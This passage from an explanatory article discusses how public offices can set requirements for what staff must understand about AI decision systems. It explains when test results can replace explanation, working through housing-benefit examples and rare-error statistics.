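Under the proposal, designers would write these aims down as requirements, specifying who should understand what, why, how deeply, with what help, what resources it will take and how it will be checked. For example, the policy officer might have to predict, from the office's records alone, which claimants a new threshold would affect. A reconstruction drill could test this ability after each release.

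Learning need not delay the work. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an AI could install a tested repair at once while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate copy of the system. If a later decision requires her to understand the fault, that decision waits until she does. They admit that managers may postpone the learning indefinitely, so someone must be responsible for it and set a date. They also suggest trying out new goals in a separate copy, so that an experiment with a 20-day limit can't become policy unnoticed.

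The proposal has no experimental support yet. The researchers evaluated it on two hypothetical cases, which they judged themselves, and they warn that this invites confirmation bias. They also found that existing tools and clearer responsibilities might be enough without new software. A city would struggle to justify spending much of its benefits budget on officers' curiosity, but the other reasons are part of a public office's purpose. The most useful idea here is to decide, before buying a system, what people should understand about it, while the office can still choose a different one.

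### When good test results are enough

Testing can replace an explanation in some parts of a decision system but not others. For example, if a model reads handwritten postcodes on application forms, nobody in the housing office needs to know how it tells a 1 from a 7. The table compares this task with decisions that need more than testing.

| Condition | Postcode reader | Where testing falls short |
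| --- | --- | --- |
| Do circumstances change? | Rarely, while the form stays the same | The supplier releases a new risk model every few months |
| Do people agree on what counts as right? | Yes | A shorter deadline speeds up decisions but causes more refusals |
| Can a rare error do great harm? | Seldom, because a letter goes astray | A tenant loses her home |
| Will anyone find out about errors later? | Yes, the letter comes back | A wrongly refused tenant gives up and never appeals |

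Rare errors are even harder to rule out when the model changes often. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a ruinous mistake in fewer than one claim in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 claims in a row without one. That takes three years at 10,000 claims a year. If the supplier replaces the model four times a year, each version handles only 2,500 claims. Even if a version made no ruinous mistakes in those claims, its error rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 12 ruined tenants a year. Knowing why the model makes its worst mistakes may let the office prevent them before it has enough claims to measure how often they happen.

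More data won't settle a disagreement about values. The office can measure how many people a 20-day limit would exclude and how much sooner the others would hear, but councillors have to decide whether the shorter wait justifies excluding those people. To decide that, they need to understand the effects of the rule, but not the code that applies it.

Organisations can sometimes add a later check where one is missing. The office could take 100 refusals at random each year, help those tenants gather their papers, and have an officer decide the claims afresh. Without such a check, it learns about wrong refusals only from people who complain, so a system that discourages complaints will look more accurate than it is. Where no check is possible, as with the defendant in jail, nobody knows what the results are, so they can't be used to justify decisions in place of good reasons.

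London's own rule, to use a black box only for the task on which it passed its tests, also requires some understanding, because somebody has to know what those tests covered. If the office trained and tested its postcode reader on paper forms and then starts accepting photographs from phones, somebody has to notice that the old results no longer apply.
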